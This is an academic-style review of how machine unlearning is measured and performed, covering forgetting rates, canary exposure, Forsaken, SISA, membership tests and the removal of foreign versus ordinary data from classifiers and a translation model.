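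### Damage to other training data

A method could reach a forgetting rate of 100% by making the model unsure about everything. To catch this, Liu and colleagues add the catastrophic forgetting rate, which applies the same membership test to training examples that nobody asked to remove:

CFR = (BT.Train − AT.Train) / BT.Train

BT.Train and AT.Train are the numbers of examples targeted for removal that the membership test classifies as training data before and after removal. The forgetting rate is the percentage drop from the first to the second, so a fall from 20,000 to 17,000 gives a rate of 15%. Forsaken's rate was 14.87% for Tiny ImageNet pictures in CIFAR-10.

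A model can remain useful despite a high rate. Forsaken's accuracy on test data fell by only 3.34 points in that experiment. Many of the retained pictures no longer looked like training data, but the model could still classify most pictures like them. The rate was 21.52% for SISA, a method that trains separate models on parts of the data and retrains those affected by a deletion. Liu and colleagues explain that each of these models sees too little data to memorise the training set strongly. SISA's rate therefore partly measures the effect of splitting the data, which is unrelated to the deletion.

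The rate only counts a net loss of members, so it also misses examples that become easier to identify as training data. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) found that two leading removal methods had this effect on more than half of the retained training examples, so deleting some people's data reduced the privacy of others whose data was kept.

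### Exposure, a measure for text

A membership test on confidence vectors does not carry over directly to a language model, because a language model does not choose between a few classes. Baluta and colleagues start from exposure, a measure Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019. The experimenter puts a random string, called a canary, into the training data and, after training, ranks the canary's loss among the losses of n random strings the model never saw. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the string, so rank 1 means the canary is the most likely string.

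exposure = log₂ n − log₂ rank

With 10,000 comparison strings, a canary has an exposure of about 13.3 bits at rank 1, about 10 bits at rank 10, and 1 bit at rank 5,000. An unseen string is equally likely to land at any rank, so its median exposure is 1 bit. The mean over many unseen strings is about 1.44 bits because a few of them rank very high by luck.

The number of comparison strings limits how high exposure can go, since no canary can rank above first. A canary that is only slightly more likely than the top comparison string scores 13.3, the same as one the model can recite perfectly. A removal method may therefore considerably weaken the model's memorisation of a perfectly recited canary before its exposure starts to fall. Liu and colleagues avoid this limit by fitting a smooth curve to the comparison strings and measuring how far into its tail the canary lies, but the result then depends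 on whether the curve is accurate in a region with no data.

Generalised exposure compares the unlearned model with a reference model. It replaces the rank with a softer quantity, g. If L(θ, x) is the loss of model θ on string x, and R is the set of comparison strings, then

g(x; θ, R) = average over r in R of L(θ, x) / ( L(θ, x) + L(θ, r) )

A value of ½ means that x is about as likely as the comparison strings, and a value near 0 means that it is much likelier. The measure is the difference between the two models:

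generalised exposure = log₂ E[ g(x; reference model, R) ] − log₂ E[ g(x; unlearned model, R) ]

E stands for the average over repeated training runs, though Baluta and colleagues mostly use one model of each kind.

Suppose every comparison string has a loss of 30 under both models. The canary also has a loss of 30 under the reference model, so its g there is ½. The next table shows what happens as removal raises the canary's loss under the other model.

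| Stage | Loss on the canary | g | Generalised exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 2 | 0.0625 | 3 bits |
| Partly removed | 10 | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| Same as the reference model | 30 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Overshot | 90 | 0.75 | −0.58 bits |

The two scales have different zero points, so their values are easy to misread. A value of 1 means no sign of memorisation on the exposure scale, but some remaining memorisation on the generalised exposure scale. Baluta and colleagues label the generalised measure "Exposure" in their plots.

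Generalised exposure also gives a lower bound on ε in the formal definition of unlearning. When δ is zero, ε is at least the absolute value of the exposure, converted from bits to natural logarithms, so one bit means that ε is at least 0.69. Zero bits do not prove that ε is zero, because the two models could differ in many ways that g does not measure.

Relative exposure removes the need for a reference model. It replaces the first term with an estimate from the original model, using a set Rₓ of unseen strings that resemble x:

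relative exposure = log₂ E[ average over r in Rₓ of g(r; original model, R) ] − log₂ E[ g(x; unlearned model, R) ]

The original model never trained on the strings in Rₓ, so its response to them is used in place of the reference model's response to x. If x is a random canary, Rₓ can contain any fresh random strings, and the first term is close to log₂ ½. For ordinary sentences, the experimenter has to find similar ones. Baluta and colleagues do this by comparing the model's internal representations, and they found that relative exposure was a good proxy for the generalised measure on these sentences.

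All three measures can overstate forgetting if the canaries share a template. Carlini and colleagues began their canaries with a fixed phrase such as "My secret is:". Baluta and colleagues avoid a shared phrase because a model could learn it as a pattern. Making one canary less likely would then make the others less likely too.

### A test for ordinary data meets foreign data

Liu and colleagues describe the shadow model's training data as half of each dataset and do not mention foreign examples. If the shadow model saw none, the membership test was trained only on responses to ordinary data. The test's error rates suggest that this affects its results on foreign data. For CIFAR-10, the test classified about 22% of ordinary unseen pictures as members, but only 4.5% of the Tiny ImageNet pictures after retraining. For IMDB, the published figures imply about 44% for unseen film reviews, compared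 with 5.5% for customer reviews after retraining.

This is probably because models are usually less confident on foreign inputs. The test treats low confidence as evidence that the model was not trained on an example, so it wrongly identifies fewer foreign examples as training data. This difference alone could make forgetting look more complete for foreign examples than for ordinary ones.

Stronger membership tests can fail on unfamiliar data in a different way. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2025) studied auditors who cannot obtain examples of the data they are testing for, for instance because the images are illegal. They tested LiRA, which trains many shadow models and compares their confidence on an example with the target model's. When the shadow models had never seen an example's class, they gave its label almost no probability. Any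 confidence the target model had in that label then looked like evidence of membership, whether or not the model had trained on the example.

With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-members, LiRA found on average only 1.4% of the members of an unseen group of CIFAR-100 classes, barely better than the 1% expected by chance. Quantile regression, which uses the target model's scores on data outside its training set to learn a separate threshold for each input, found 3.8%.

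An experimenter who builds the forget set can avoid the problem because they have access to more foreign data. They can train each shadow model on its own 200 foreign pictures, labelled by the same rule as the forget set, and use other foreign pictures as non-members in the test. This takes several shadow models, because each one provides only 200 foreign members to learn from.

### Averages and overshooting

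Suppose an unlearned model assigns 80% confidence to the correct label for each of two pictures in the forget set. Models that were not trained on the first picture give it 99%, because it is an easy picture of a dog. Models that were not trained on the second give it 30%. A test that labels everything above 90% a member would label both pictures non-members, even though 80% is suspiciously low for the first and suspiciously high for the second.

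Hayes and colleagues call a test that applies one rule to all examples a population test, such as the shadow-model test with halved data. Their alternative, U-LiRA, uses a separate rule for each example. It trains some models with the example and then unlearns it, and trains others without it. It fits a bell curve to each group's confidence in the example's label and checks which curve better matches the confidence of the model under test.

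The main experiment used 256 networks trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. Removing sets of 200 pictures from a single class produced 10,240 unlearned models. Before removal, both kinds of test were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best removal methods, the population test's accuracy fell below 55% (guessing gives 50%), but U-LiRA still identified the removed pictures substantially better. The U-LiRA results also showed that pictures are forgotten at different speeds, so no single stopping point suits all of them.

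Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, add that random forget sets understate the risk because they contain mostly examples that the model hardly memorised. Their test, RULI, targets strongly memorised examples and measures privacy and efficacy separately. To measure privacy, it checks whether someone with only the unlearned model can tell a removed example from one that was never in the training set. To measure efficacy, it checks whether the unlearned model's output on a removed example matches a retrained model's output. The two results can differ because removal also changes a model's outputs on examples it never saw.

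When RULI wrongly flagged 1% of unseen examples, it identified at least 20% of the pictures that a version of gradient ascent had removed from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models. Naderloui and colleagues also found that strongly memorised examples leaked more when the forget set mixed them with ordinary ones. They suspect that averaging the updates over the mixture makes the change too small for the strongly memorised examples. Foreign examples are often strongly memorised, so a forget set made only of them may be easier to unlearn than a real deletion request that also includes ordinary examples.

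The dog at 80% illustrates overshooting, because an attacker who knows how easy the picture is can infer that somebody removed it. Removed foreign examples can stand out too. Liu and colleagues note that a model usually favours some classes even when the input is meaningless, so it would be unusual for a model to give a removed skirt equal probabilities for every class. For text, Baluta and colleagues read negative exposure as a sign of overshooting. Averaging can hide it, since canaries at +3 and −3 bits average to zero.

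The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes the common practice of counting an example as unlearned once a test classifies it as a non-member. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that this is a mistake, because removed examples can lie in a different part of the model's internal feature space from examples it was never trained on. A test trained only to separate members from non-members can't be relied on to classify removed examples correctly.

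Sun and colleagues' method trains no shadow models. It treats the features of the forget set as a mixture of member and non-member features and estimates the non-member share, ρ. If a feature averaged 10 for members, 2 for non-members and 4 for the forget set, the averages alone would give a ρ of 0.75. The method also uses how the features vary together, and it resamples the forget set to show how stable the estimate is. They report that it beat all the membership tests they compared it with. But it still has a weakness it was meant to fix. Because ρ cannot exceed 1, a forget set that averaged −2 would count as completely forgotten, although it had moved well past the non-members.

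*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) also avoids training extra models, by testing for statistical dependence within the forget set as a whole. This needs much less compute than U-LiRA, but one result for the whole set cannot be used to tell which individual examples are still exposed.

### Why output scores cannot prove forgetting

Every measure so far except ρ uses only the model's outputs. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such measure can establish that a trained network has lost the data. One can add the original model's hidden features to any unlearned model and connect them to the output with weights of zero. The combined model gives the same outputs as the unlearned model on every input, so it gets the same score on every output test. But its hidden layer still contains all the original model's features,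 and a probe, which is a simple linear classifier trained on that layer, can read out the information in them.

The proof assumes that the network can have such extra features. If the features are fixed and known and only a linear final layer can change, the outputs can determine the model completely. The result is also one-sided, because an output test can still show that forgetting has failed.

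Nobody is likely to build the combined model on purpose, but ordinary removal methods can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 14 methods to remove the digit 3 from a small classifier of handwritten digits. Almost all of them reduced accuracy on the digit to 0.6% or less. One method deleted the output for "3" and left every hidden layer unchanged.

A second experiment is closer to foreign data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a trigger pattern and a wrong label to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, so that the network learned to give the wrong label when the trigger was present. They then edited one layer, using only 10% of the altered pictures. Before the edit, the trigger's success rate was between 77% and nearly 100%, depending on its type. The edit reduced it to between 1.5% and 7.8%. When the edit was in the last layer, a single training step on 120 clean and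 8 altered pictures raised the rate back to 76–100%. A network that had never learned the trigger stayed at 1–2% after the same step.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared models' hidden layers directly, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical representations. Models retrained without the forget set averaged 0.80 when compared with each other. Models produced by several removal methods scored substantially lower against the retrained models, even though those methods had almost eliminated accuracy on the forget set and weakened the membership signal.

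Low similarity to a retrained model doesn't show whether an unlearned model kept too much or erased too much. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore retrain several reference models with different random seeds and apply the same probe to each, which gives a band of scores. A score of zero would be too low a target, because a network that never saw a 3 can still partly separate 3s from other digits by how much they resemble those digits. An unlearned model that scores above the band has kept information, and one that scores below it has erased too much. In the digit experiment, gradient-based methods left the model able to relearn the digit better than the retrained models could, while edits that removed directions from a layer fell below the band. No method scored inside the band on every probe.

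Falling inside the band is not proof either, since another probe or layer might still reveal the data. After one of the edits, a probe at the edited layer explained only 1.4% of the difference between 3s and other digits, but a probe one layer later explained 46%. Experimenters who use this check should therefore report results for every layer.

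## Removing foreign examples from a classifier

Developers who find that a classifier has memorised foreign examples can retrain it, retrain part of it, subtract the examples' recorded contributions, or adjust the trained weights directly. Liu and colleagues compared all four on forget sets of 200 foreign examples. Their method, Forsaken, adjusts the weights.

### Four ways to remove an example

Full retraining is exact but slow. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA to limit how much has to be retrained. Developers divide the training set into shards, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. Within a shard, they train on one slice after another and save the weights after each. To remove an example, they return to the weights saved just before its slice and continue training without it. The removal is exact because the saved weights never depended on the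 example.

The time SISA saves depends on how many shards contain forget examples. Liu and colleagues used ten shards of 100 slices each. If 200 forget examples are distributed at random, each shard contains about 20, and the earliest affected slice is on average about the fifth, so almost all the training has to be repeated. For CIFAR-10 with Tiny ImageNet pictures inserted, SISA took 1,002 seconds and full retraining took 1,089. SISA should save much more time when removing a single accidental upload, if the developers keep each user's data in one shard.

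Splitting the data also lowers accuracy. When CIFAR-10 contained mislabelled STL-10 pictures, SISA lost 1.1 points of test accuracy with two shards, 3.6 with four and 14.8 with ten.

Gradient subtraction works when a model depends on its training data only through sums. For example, a naive Bayes spam filter counts how often each word occurs in spam, so subtracting one message's words from the counts gives exactly the filter that retraining would give. In a neural network, however, each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced. Without the removed example, all the later gradients would have been different too, so the recorded gradients are the wrong amounts to subtract. Liu and colleagues recorded the forget set's gradients in every pass through the data and subtracted them in one additional pass. This did such severe damage that in four of the six foreign-data experiments,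 more than 70% of the training examples that the membership test had recognised no longer looked like training data.

Adjusting the trained weights starts from an estimate of how they would differ if the example had been absent. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, give the standard estimate for removing an example z from n training examples:

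θ without z ≈ θ + (1/n) · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here θ is the trained weights and ∇ℓ(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient of the average loss changes with the weights. The image network in the Forsaken experiments has 14.77 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ entries and be far too large to store or invert. Liu, Wu and colleagues replace H⁻¹/n with a fixed step size, which turns the formula into gradient ascent. But the Hessian contains information about the other training data, and without that information the update can make the model forget too much, so they add a correction based on the gradients of the remaining data.

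### How Forsaken changes the weights

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the loss on the forget set can keep rising. Forsaken instead specifies what the model should predict for the forget set and searches for a small change in the weights that produces those predictions.

1. The developers choose a target distribution P, which gives the probability that the model should assign to each class.
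2. An optimiser proposes a change μ, with one number for every weight in the network.
3. The weights move by that change times a fixed step size ξ, so θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ξμₜ.
4. The updated model classifies the forget set, and the loss function compares its predictions with P.
5. The optimiser uses the result to improve μ, and steps 3 to 5 repeat for a set number of iterations.

Liu and colleagues call μ a "mask gradient" and the optimiser a "mask gradient generator". The generator is L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients, and not a second neural network that switches neurons off, as the names suggest. They chose L-BFGS because it converges more steadily than simpler optimisers, though more slowly.

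The optimiser minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = KL(predictions on the forget set, P) + λ · Σ ω(d) · |μ(d)|

The sum runs over all the weights d. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose the target for a skirt is 50% bird, 30% cat and 20% truck, while the model predicts 98%, 1% and 1%. The divergence from target to prediction is then

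0.5 · ln(0.5/0.98) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.01) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.01) ≈ 1.28

If the prediction moves to 60%, 25% and 15%, the divergence falls to about 0.02. Swapping the order of the two distributions would change the first divergence to about 0.60. Liu and colleagues do not specify the order in their description.

The second term is an L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of every change. In its plain form, with ω equal to 1 throughout, it treats all weights alike. That blocks some harmless changes that would help forgetting and permits others that damage the model. The weighted form therefore charges more for changing a weight that matters to ordinary data:

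ω(d) = average over x in D₀ of | ∂(loss on x) / ∂θ(d) |

D₀ is a small sample of the retain set, less than 1% of the training data. If ω is 0.5 for one weight and 0.01 for another, and λ is 10, changing the first weight by 0.02 adds 0.1 to the loss, while the same change to the second adds 0.002. If both changes bring the predictions equally close to the target, the optimiser will change the second weight more. The formula takes absolute values before averaging because gradients from different examples largely cancel out at the end of training, so a plain average would make every weight look unimportant.

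Forsaken never trains on the retain set, so it needs only the forget set, the sample D₀ and some unseen examples for the target. This also makes it suitable for federated learning, where users keep their data and send a server only weight updates. A user can compute μ locally and send it in place of an ordinary gradient.

### What the model should predict afterwards

Forsaken uses the original model's predictions on foreign examples that it was not trained on as the target. For a classifier of the digits 0 to 9, the developers could collect pictures of letters, run the model on them, and average its predictions over the letters that it put in the same class. Liu and colleagues consider uniform predictions ideal, because a model with no information about an input should favour no class, but they reject this target in practice because real networks favour some classes even on meaningless input.

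It is unclear from the description which average applies to each forget-set example. If the target for a skirt labelled "bird" is averaged over foreign pictures that the model classifies as birds, "bird" still scores highest in the target. Forsaken would then lower the model's confidence without changing its answer. The formal definition averages over all the unseen foreign examples, which gives a flatter target and is more likely to change the answer. Anyone reproducing the method has to choose between these two averages.

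Averaging may also cause overshooting. Suppose a reference model gives one picture of a skirt a 90% probability of being a bird and 10% of being a truck, and gives another the reverse. The average is 50% for each class. A model that matches this average will be less confident about both pictures than a model that never saw them. This probably helps explain why Forsaken left fewer recognisable Tiny ImageNet pictures than retraining did.

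Foreign data that share a pattern are a more serious problem. If every inserted bottle has the label "bird", the original model will classify unseen bottles as birds too. A target copied from those predictions favours "bird", so the model keeps the rule it learned. Liu and colleagues used forget sets with a mix of labels, so their results may not show this problem.

For in-distribution data, Forsaken takes its target from 1,000 test examples instead. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* develops the same idea. For each batch of forget-set examples, the method averages the original model's predictions on held-out examples drawn with the same mix of classes, then trains the model to give that average on the forget set. It also trains on retained examples instead of penalizing weight changes.

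In that study's test of forgetting a random 1% of CIFAR-10, the method's average gap from retraining was 1.21 points. The gap was 1.64 for SalUn, which trains the model towards random labels for the forget set but changes only the weights most relevant to that set. Plain gradient ascent had a gap of 3.82, barely below the original model's 3.88. Copying predictions on unseen data can therefore compete with current methods, at least for ordinary examples.

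The same study supports the worry about shared patterns. For random forget sets, targets from the original model were about as good as those from a retrained model. When the forget set was a whole class, the retrained model gave better targets, because the two models differed systematically and averaging did not remove the difference.

### Speed and lost accuracy

Liu and colleagues used VGG-16, a standard image network, for the picture tasks and small networks with 0.25 to 5.26 million weights for the text tasks. Forsaken took 16 seconds to remove the Tiny ImageNet pictures from the CIFAR-10 model, compared with 1,089 seconds for retraining. Across the six foreign-data experiments, Forsaken was 68 to 158 times faster than retraining.

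Forsaken's running time grows with the size of the forget set and the number of iterations, but not with the size of the training set. Removing 50 pictures took 4 seconds and removing 300 took 25. If that growth continued, it would take as long as retraining once the forget set reached about 13,500 pictures.

The experiment with 90 Tiny ImageNet classes as the task shows how the four approaches compare.

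| Method | Forgetting rate | Change in test accuracy, points | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 93.51% | +2.06 | 2,011 |
| SISA | 91.59% | −12.25 | 1,924 |
| Gradient subtraction | 75.70% | −47.05 | 54 |
| Forsaken | 96.63% | −3.12 | 16 |

Retraining improved the model and Forsaken made it worse, leaving a gap of about five points between them. For Tiny ImageNet pictures in CIFAR-10, the gap was about 4.4 points.

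The penalty controls Forsaken's trade-off between forgetting and accuracy. Each cell in the next table gives the forgetting rate, then the loss of test accuracy in points. The two larger values of λ appear to belong to the weighted penalty and the two smaller ones to the plain penalty.

| Penalty | Tiny ImageNet in CIFAR-10 | Customer reviews in IMDB | Reuters, 35 and 11 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
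| None | 97.72%, 8.54 | 98.46%, 6.21 | 97.39%, 7.85 |
| Plain, λ = 0.1 | 97.72%, 4.96 | 94.43%, 4.14 | 93.39%, 5.59 |
| Plain, λ = 1 | 87.75%, 3.50 | 88.72%, 2.32 | 85.54%, 2.64 |
| Weighted, λ = 10 | 98.29%, 3.34 | 98.46%, 2.66 | 96.35%, 4.61 |
| Weighted, λ = 100 | 78.97%, 1.13 | 89.74%, 0.67 | 86.98%, 1.19 |

The weighting clearly helps on CIFAR-10. The plain penalty at λ = 1 and the weighted one at λ = 10 reduce accuracy by about the same amount, but the forgetting rate is 10.5 points higher with weighting. Running more iterations does not make up for a weaker penalty, since Forsaken usually reached its best forgetting rate after tens of iterations and further iterations mainly reduced accuracy.

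Liu and colleagues recommend a strong penalty unless the forgetting requirement is strict, because they consider a rate of 80% enough to prevent an attacker from extracting private data. On CIFAR-10, the strongest setting leaves about 37 of the pictures looking like training data, while retraining leaves nine, so its forgetting is incomplete by that standard. Retraining's rate of 94.89% lies between the results for λ = 10 and λ = 100. A value of λ between these might therefore come closer to retraining and lose less accuracy than the default of 10.

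The accuracy losses for individual datasets are uncertain. The table lists losses of 3.34, 2.66 and 4.61 points for CIFAR-10, IMDB and Reuters, but Liu and colleagues' table comparing neural networks with simpler models lists the same three numbers for IMDB, Reuters and 20 Newsgroups. At least one of the two tables must have misplaced rows.

### Foreign and ordinary forget sets compared

Liu and colleagues also removed 200 random in-distribution examples from a model for each of the five tasks. Forsaken's forgetting rate was 95.7% to 98.5% for foreign data and 86.3% to 94.0% for in-distribution data. They conclude that in-distribution data are harder to unlearn because they are more relevant to the task.

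However, retraining shows a similar difference. The next table gives the forgetting rates and the number of forget-set examples that the membership test still classified as members after removal. These counts follow from the published rates and the number of members before removal.

| Task and forget set | Rate, retraining | Rate, Forsaken | Members left, retraining | Members left, Forsaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
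| CIFAR-10, mislabelled STL-10 | 93.45% | 97.62% | 11 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 94.89% | 98.29% | 9 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 85.32% | 88.63% | 25 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 96.58% | 95.73% | 4 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 94.24% | 87.96% | 11 | 23 |
| IMDB, customer reviews | 94.36% | 98.46% | 11 | 3 |
| IMDB, ordinary | 84.77% | 94.04% | 23 | 9 |
| Reuters, held-out topics | 94.79% | 96.35% | 10 | 7 |
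| Reuters, ordinary | 83.13% | 86.25% | 27 | 22 |
| 20 Newsgroups, held-out groups | 95.06% | 97.53% | 8 | 4 |
| 20 Newsgroups, ordinary | 85.47% | 90.12% | 25 | 17 |

After retraining, the membership test is wrong whenever it still labels a removed example as a member, because the retrained model never saw that example. The test makes this mistake more often on ordinary examples than on foreign ones, so the difference between the two types under retraining estimates how much of any measured difference between them comes from the test itself.

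For CIFAR-10 with Tiny ImageNet pictures, the forgetting rate is 9.6 points higher for foreign data than for ordinary data under both retraining and Forsaken, so the measure itself can account for the whole difference. With STL-10 pictures, it accounts for 8.1 of the 9.0 points. On the three text tasks, the difference is larger under retraining than under Forsaken, so the forgetting rates are no evidence that Forsaken works less well on ordinary text than on foreign text.

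CIFAR-100 is the only task on which the forgetting rates suggest that Forsaken removed ordinary data less completely than foreign data. Retraining scores 94.24% on ordinary pictures, only 2.3 points below its score on foreign ones, while Forsaken's scores differ by 7.8 points. The CIFAR-100 network classifies only about half of the test pictures correctly, so it is probably less confident about unseen pictures, and the test wrongly classifies fewer of them as members. Forsaken leaves 23 ordinary pictures that look like training data, about 12 more than retraining does.

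The published figures are also inconsistent, so the size of the measure's effect is uncertain. The membership test's stated accuracy implies that it classifies about 44% of unseen film reviews as members. About 88 of the 200 removed reviews should therefore still look like members after retraining, but the forgetting rate implies 23. For CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives about 45 pictures, while the forgetting rate implies 25. If the stated accuracies are right, the measure favours foreign data even more than the table suggests.

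Yoo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PeriUn*, show why retraining changes little for many ordinary examples. They removed random sets of 3,000 pictures from several image classifiers and compared the predictions for each picture before and after retraining. Predictions barely changed for pictures on which the original model was very confident. Those that went from right to wrong were mainly for low-confidence pictures near the boundary between two classes. A membership test that relies on confidence will therefore still classify the pictures with unchanged predictions as members of the training set.

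Their method, PeriUn, therefore passes only the low-confidence part of the forget set to an existing removal method. This brought models closer to retrained ones, but the selection rule could fail on foreign data. A model is usually confident about an ordinary picture of a dog because the picture is easy, but if it is confident about a skirt labelled "bird", it has memorised that example. PeriUn would not select that skirt for removal, although retraining without it would change the prediction completely.

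Forsaken's loss of accuracy is separate evidence because it does not depend on the membership test. Liu and colleagues report a larger loss after removing ordinary data than after removing foreign data, though they show it only in plots. They explain that a model's predictions on seen and unseen ordinary examples are already close, which slows the method and leads to more damage. This is not fully convincing, since predictions that start closer to their target should need a smaller change. Damage to similar retained examples is a more plausible cause.

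### Memorisation and overlap with retained data

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, found that the damage from gradient ascent and random labels concentrates on examples close to the forget set in the network's internal representation. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), for example, the forget set was CIFAR-100's "aquarium fish" class. Four methods, including SalUn, almost eliminated accuracy on that class but also reduced accuracy on the retained data, especially on the other four classes of fish. Fine-tuning on the retained data protected those four classes but left accuracy on aquarium fish much higher than the other methods did.

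Foreign examples should have fewer such neighbours, but a picture that looks foreign to a person may not be isolated inside the network. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) studied overlap and memorisation separately. It measured overlap by comparing the spread of the forget and retain sets in the network's representation with the distance between their centres. Every method tested did worse when the overlap was high. Methods that train towards random labels declined most, probably because pushing one example towards a wrong class also pushes its retained neighbours there.

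Zhao and colleagues then built three forget sets of 3,000 pictures with low, medium and high memorisation scores. All three overlapped heavily with the retain set, so even atypical, strongly memorised pictures did not form a separate group. These pictures came from the task's own data, so foreign pictures may behave differently, but measurements would be needed to show that their overlap is low.

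Zhao and colleagues score each method by comparing the unlearned model's accuracy with the retrained model's on the forget set, the retain set and the test data. They subtract each difference from 1 and multiply the three results. Differences of 10, 2 and 3 points give 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.86, and a perfect match gives 1. Most methods scored lower as memorisation increased. For the least memorised pictures, even the model before unlearning scored well. Random-label methods instead scored best on strongly memorised pictures, where retraining also gives low accuracy, and removed too much from the others.

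This seems to contradict the claim that foreign data are easier to unlearn, since foreign examples are usually strongly memorised, but the two studies measure different things. The forgetting rate rewards overshooting, while Zhao and colleagues' score penalises any departure from retraining. Strong memorisation gives a method more to remove, but low overlap would let it remove the example with less damage. Experiments are needed to show which effect matters more for foreign data.

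One method may therefore not suit a whole deletion request. Zhao and colleagues mixed pictures with low, medium and high memorisation scores in one CIFAR-10 forget set. When they removed everything at once, fine-tuning on the retain set scored 0.849 and SalUn scored 0.731. The score rose to 0.965 when they left the least memorised pictures alone, used fine-tuning for the middle group and applied SalUn to the most memorised. Dividing the forget set at random did not help, so the benefit came from sorting by memorisation. Developers who receive a request that mixes foreign and ordinary examples have good reason to try the same approach.

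### Features that foreign data can suppress

Forsaken lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the model trained without foreign pictures did slightly better than the original. One possible reason is that foreign examples can stop a model from learning something useful, and erasing those examples later will not teach the model what it missed. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich prove that this can happen in a simple model in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (2026).

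Each input has an easy clue that always predicts the label, and a pair of numbers whose product also carries information about it. In the retain set, the product's sign agrees with the label. In the forget set, which can be arbitrarily small, the sign is reversed and the numbers are larger, so that the two sets' effects cancel out. A model trained on all the data learns only the easy clue, but a model retrained without the forget set relies on the product instead. The forget set resembles systematically mislabelled data because its inputs and labels are paired by a foreign rule.

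Training the original model towards random labels never reproduces this change, even when combined with fine-tuning on the retain set. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance between the two clues, but under some conditions it needs almost as much training as retraining from scratch. The proof does not cover Forsaken, but Forsaken seems poorly suited to recovering a suppressed feature because it has no term that rewards learning from the retain set.

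Dolgova and colleagues also tested eight current unlearning methods on a CIFAR-100 network, removing one class from each of the 20 superclasses. They then kept each network's learned features fixed and trained a new output layer to classify flowers. Accuracy was 90.3% with the retrained model's features and 89.7% with the original model's. It fell to 80.4% with SalUn's features and 75.5% with random labelling's, although most of the methods had done well on standard unlearning measures. Another method kept 89.7%, but its features were almost unchanged from the original. Test accuracy on the original task can therefore miss part of the damage to a network's features, and Liu and colleagues did not run a transfer test like this one.

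Liu and colleagues' comparison between data types is best read as an early result. Their CIFAR-10 network fitted its training data almost perfectly but reached only 77% on test data, while the retrained network in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* reached 94%. A gap this large between training and test accuracy makes training examples unusually easy to recognise. Current comparisons mostly use random or whole-class forget sets from the task's own data, and those by Zhao and colleagues, Dolgova and colleagues and *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* do not include Forsaken. No published study appears to have repeated Liu and colleagues' comparison with current methods, using foreign and ordinary forget sets of equal size in the same network. It is therefore unknown whether foreign examples are easier to remove with those methods than ordinary ones.

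## Removing foreign text from a language model

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one, so it has no class labels for an experimenter to swap. Researchers instead mix canaries, the random strings used to measure exposure, into the training text. Nothing else in the data helps a model predict a canary, so the model can reproduce one only by memorizing it. Experiments with canaries suggest that foreign text is easy to remove, but most real foreign text has more in common with the rest of the training data than a random string does.

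### Canaries with and without a template

Each of Carlini and colleagues' canaries opens with a fixed phrase that imitates the text around a personal identifier accidentally left in the training data. Baluta and colleagues omit this template and use ten random letters and digits for each canary. A template can make forgetting look more complete than it is, as a worked example shows.

The loss on a string is the sum of the losses on its tokens. Suppose the template adds 0 to the loss, a memorised secret adds 2, and an unseen secret adds 30. A canary then has a generalised exposure of 3 bits. Gradient ascent on some of the canaries makes the template unlikely, which adds 40 to the loss of every string that begins with it. The remaining canaries now have a loss of 42, compared with 70 for strings with unseen secrets, and their generalised exposure drops to about 0.4 bits. Yet the model would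 still be as likely as before to complete the template with any of the remaining canaries' secrets.

Measuring the loss on the secret alone avoids this error, but it does not help if the model has learned a shared representation of all the canaries, because gradient ascent on one canary then actually weakens the others.

Liu and colleagues tested Forsaken on 100 canaries that they made by Carlini's method and added to the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The model was a two-layer LSTM, an older type of language model. The canaries' average exposure fell as the forgetting rate rose. Liu and colleagues cite Carlini's finding that an attacker has almost no chance of extracting a string with an exposure below 10, and argue from this experiment that a forgetting rate of 80% is enough.

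This evidence is weak. Individual canaries can score above 10 even when the average is below it, and a shared template may have exaggerated the fall. Liu and colleagues also state that membership tests work only for classifiers, but they do not explain how they computed a forgetting rate for a language model. They did not remove any ordinary text for comparison.

### Random strings and ordinary sentences compared

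Baluta and colleagues made that comparison with T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters, which they trained to translate between German and English. The training data contained 4.6 million sentence pairs, plus six forget sets of 512 examples each:

| | Foreign | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Forget examples | Random ten-character strings | Sentence pairs from the validation data |
| Copies of each example in the training data | 1, 10 or 100, depending on the set | 1, 10 or 100, depending on the set |
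| Comparison strings for exposure | 10,000 new random strings | 3,003 sentence pairs from the test data |

Baluta and colleagues trained the reference model on the 4.6 million pairs alone. Strictly, each forget set needs its own reference model, trained on those pairs and the other five forget sets. They use one reference model for all six sets because the sets, including all their copies, make up only about 2.4% of the training examples.

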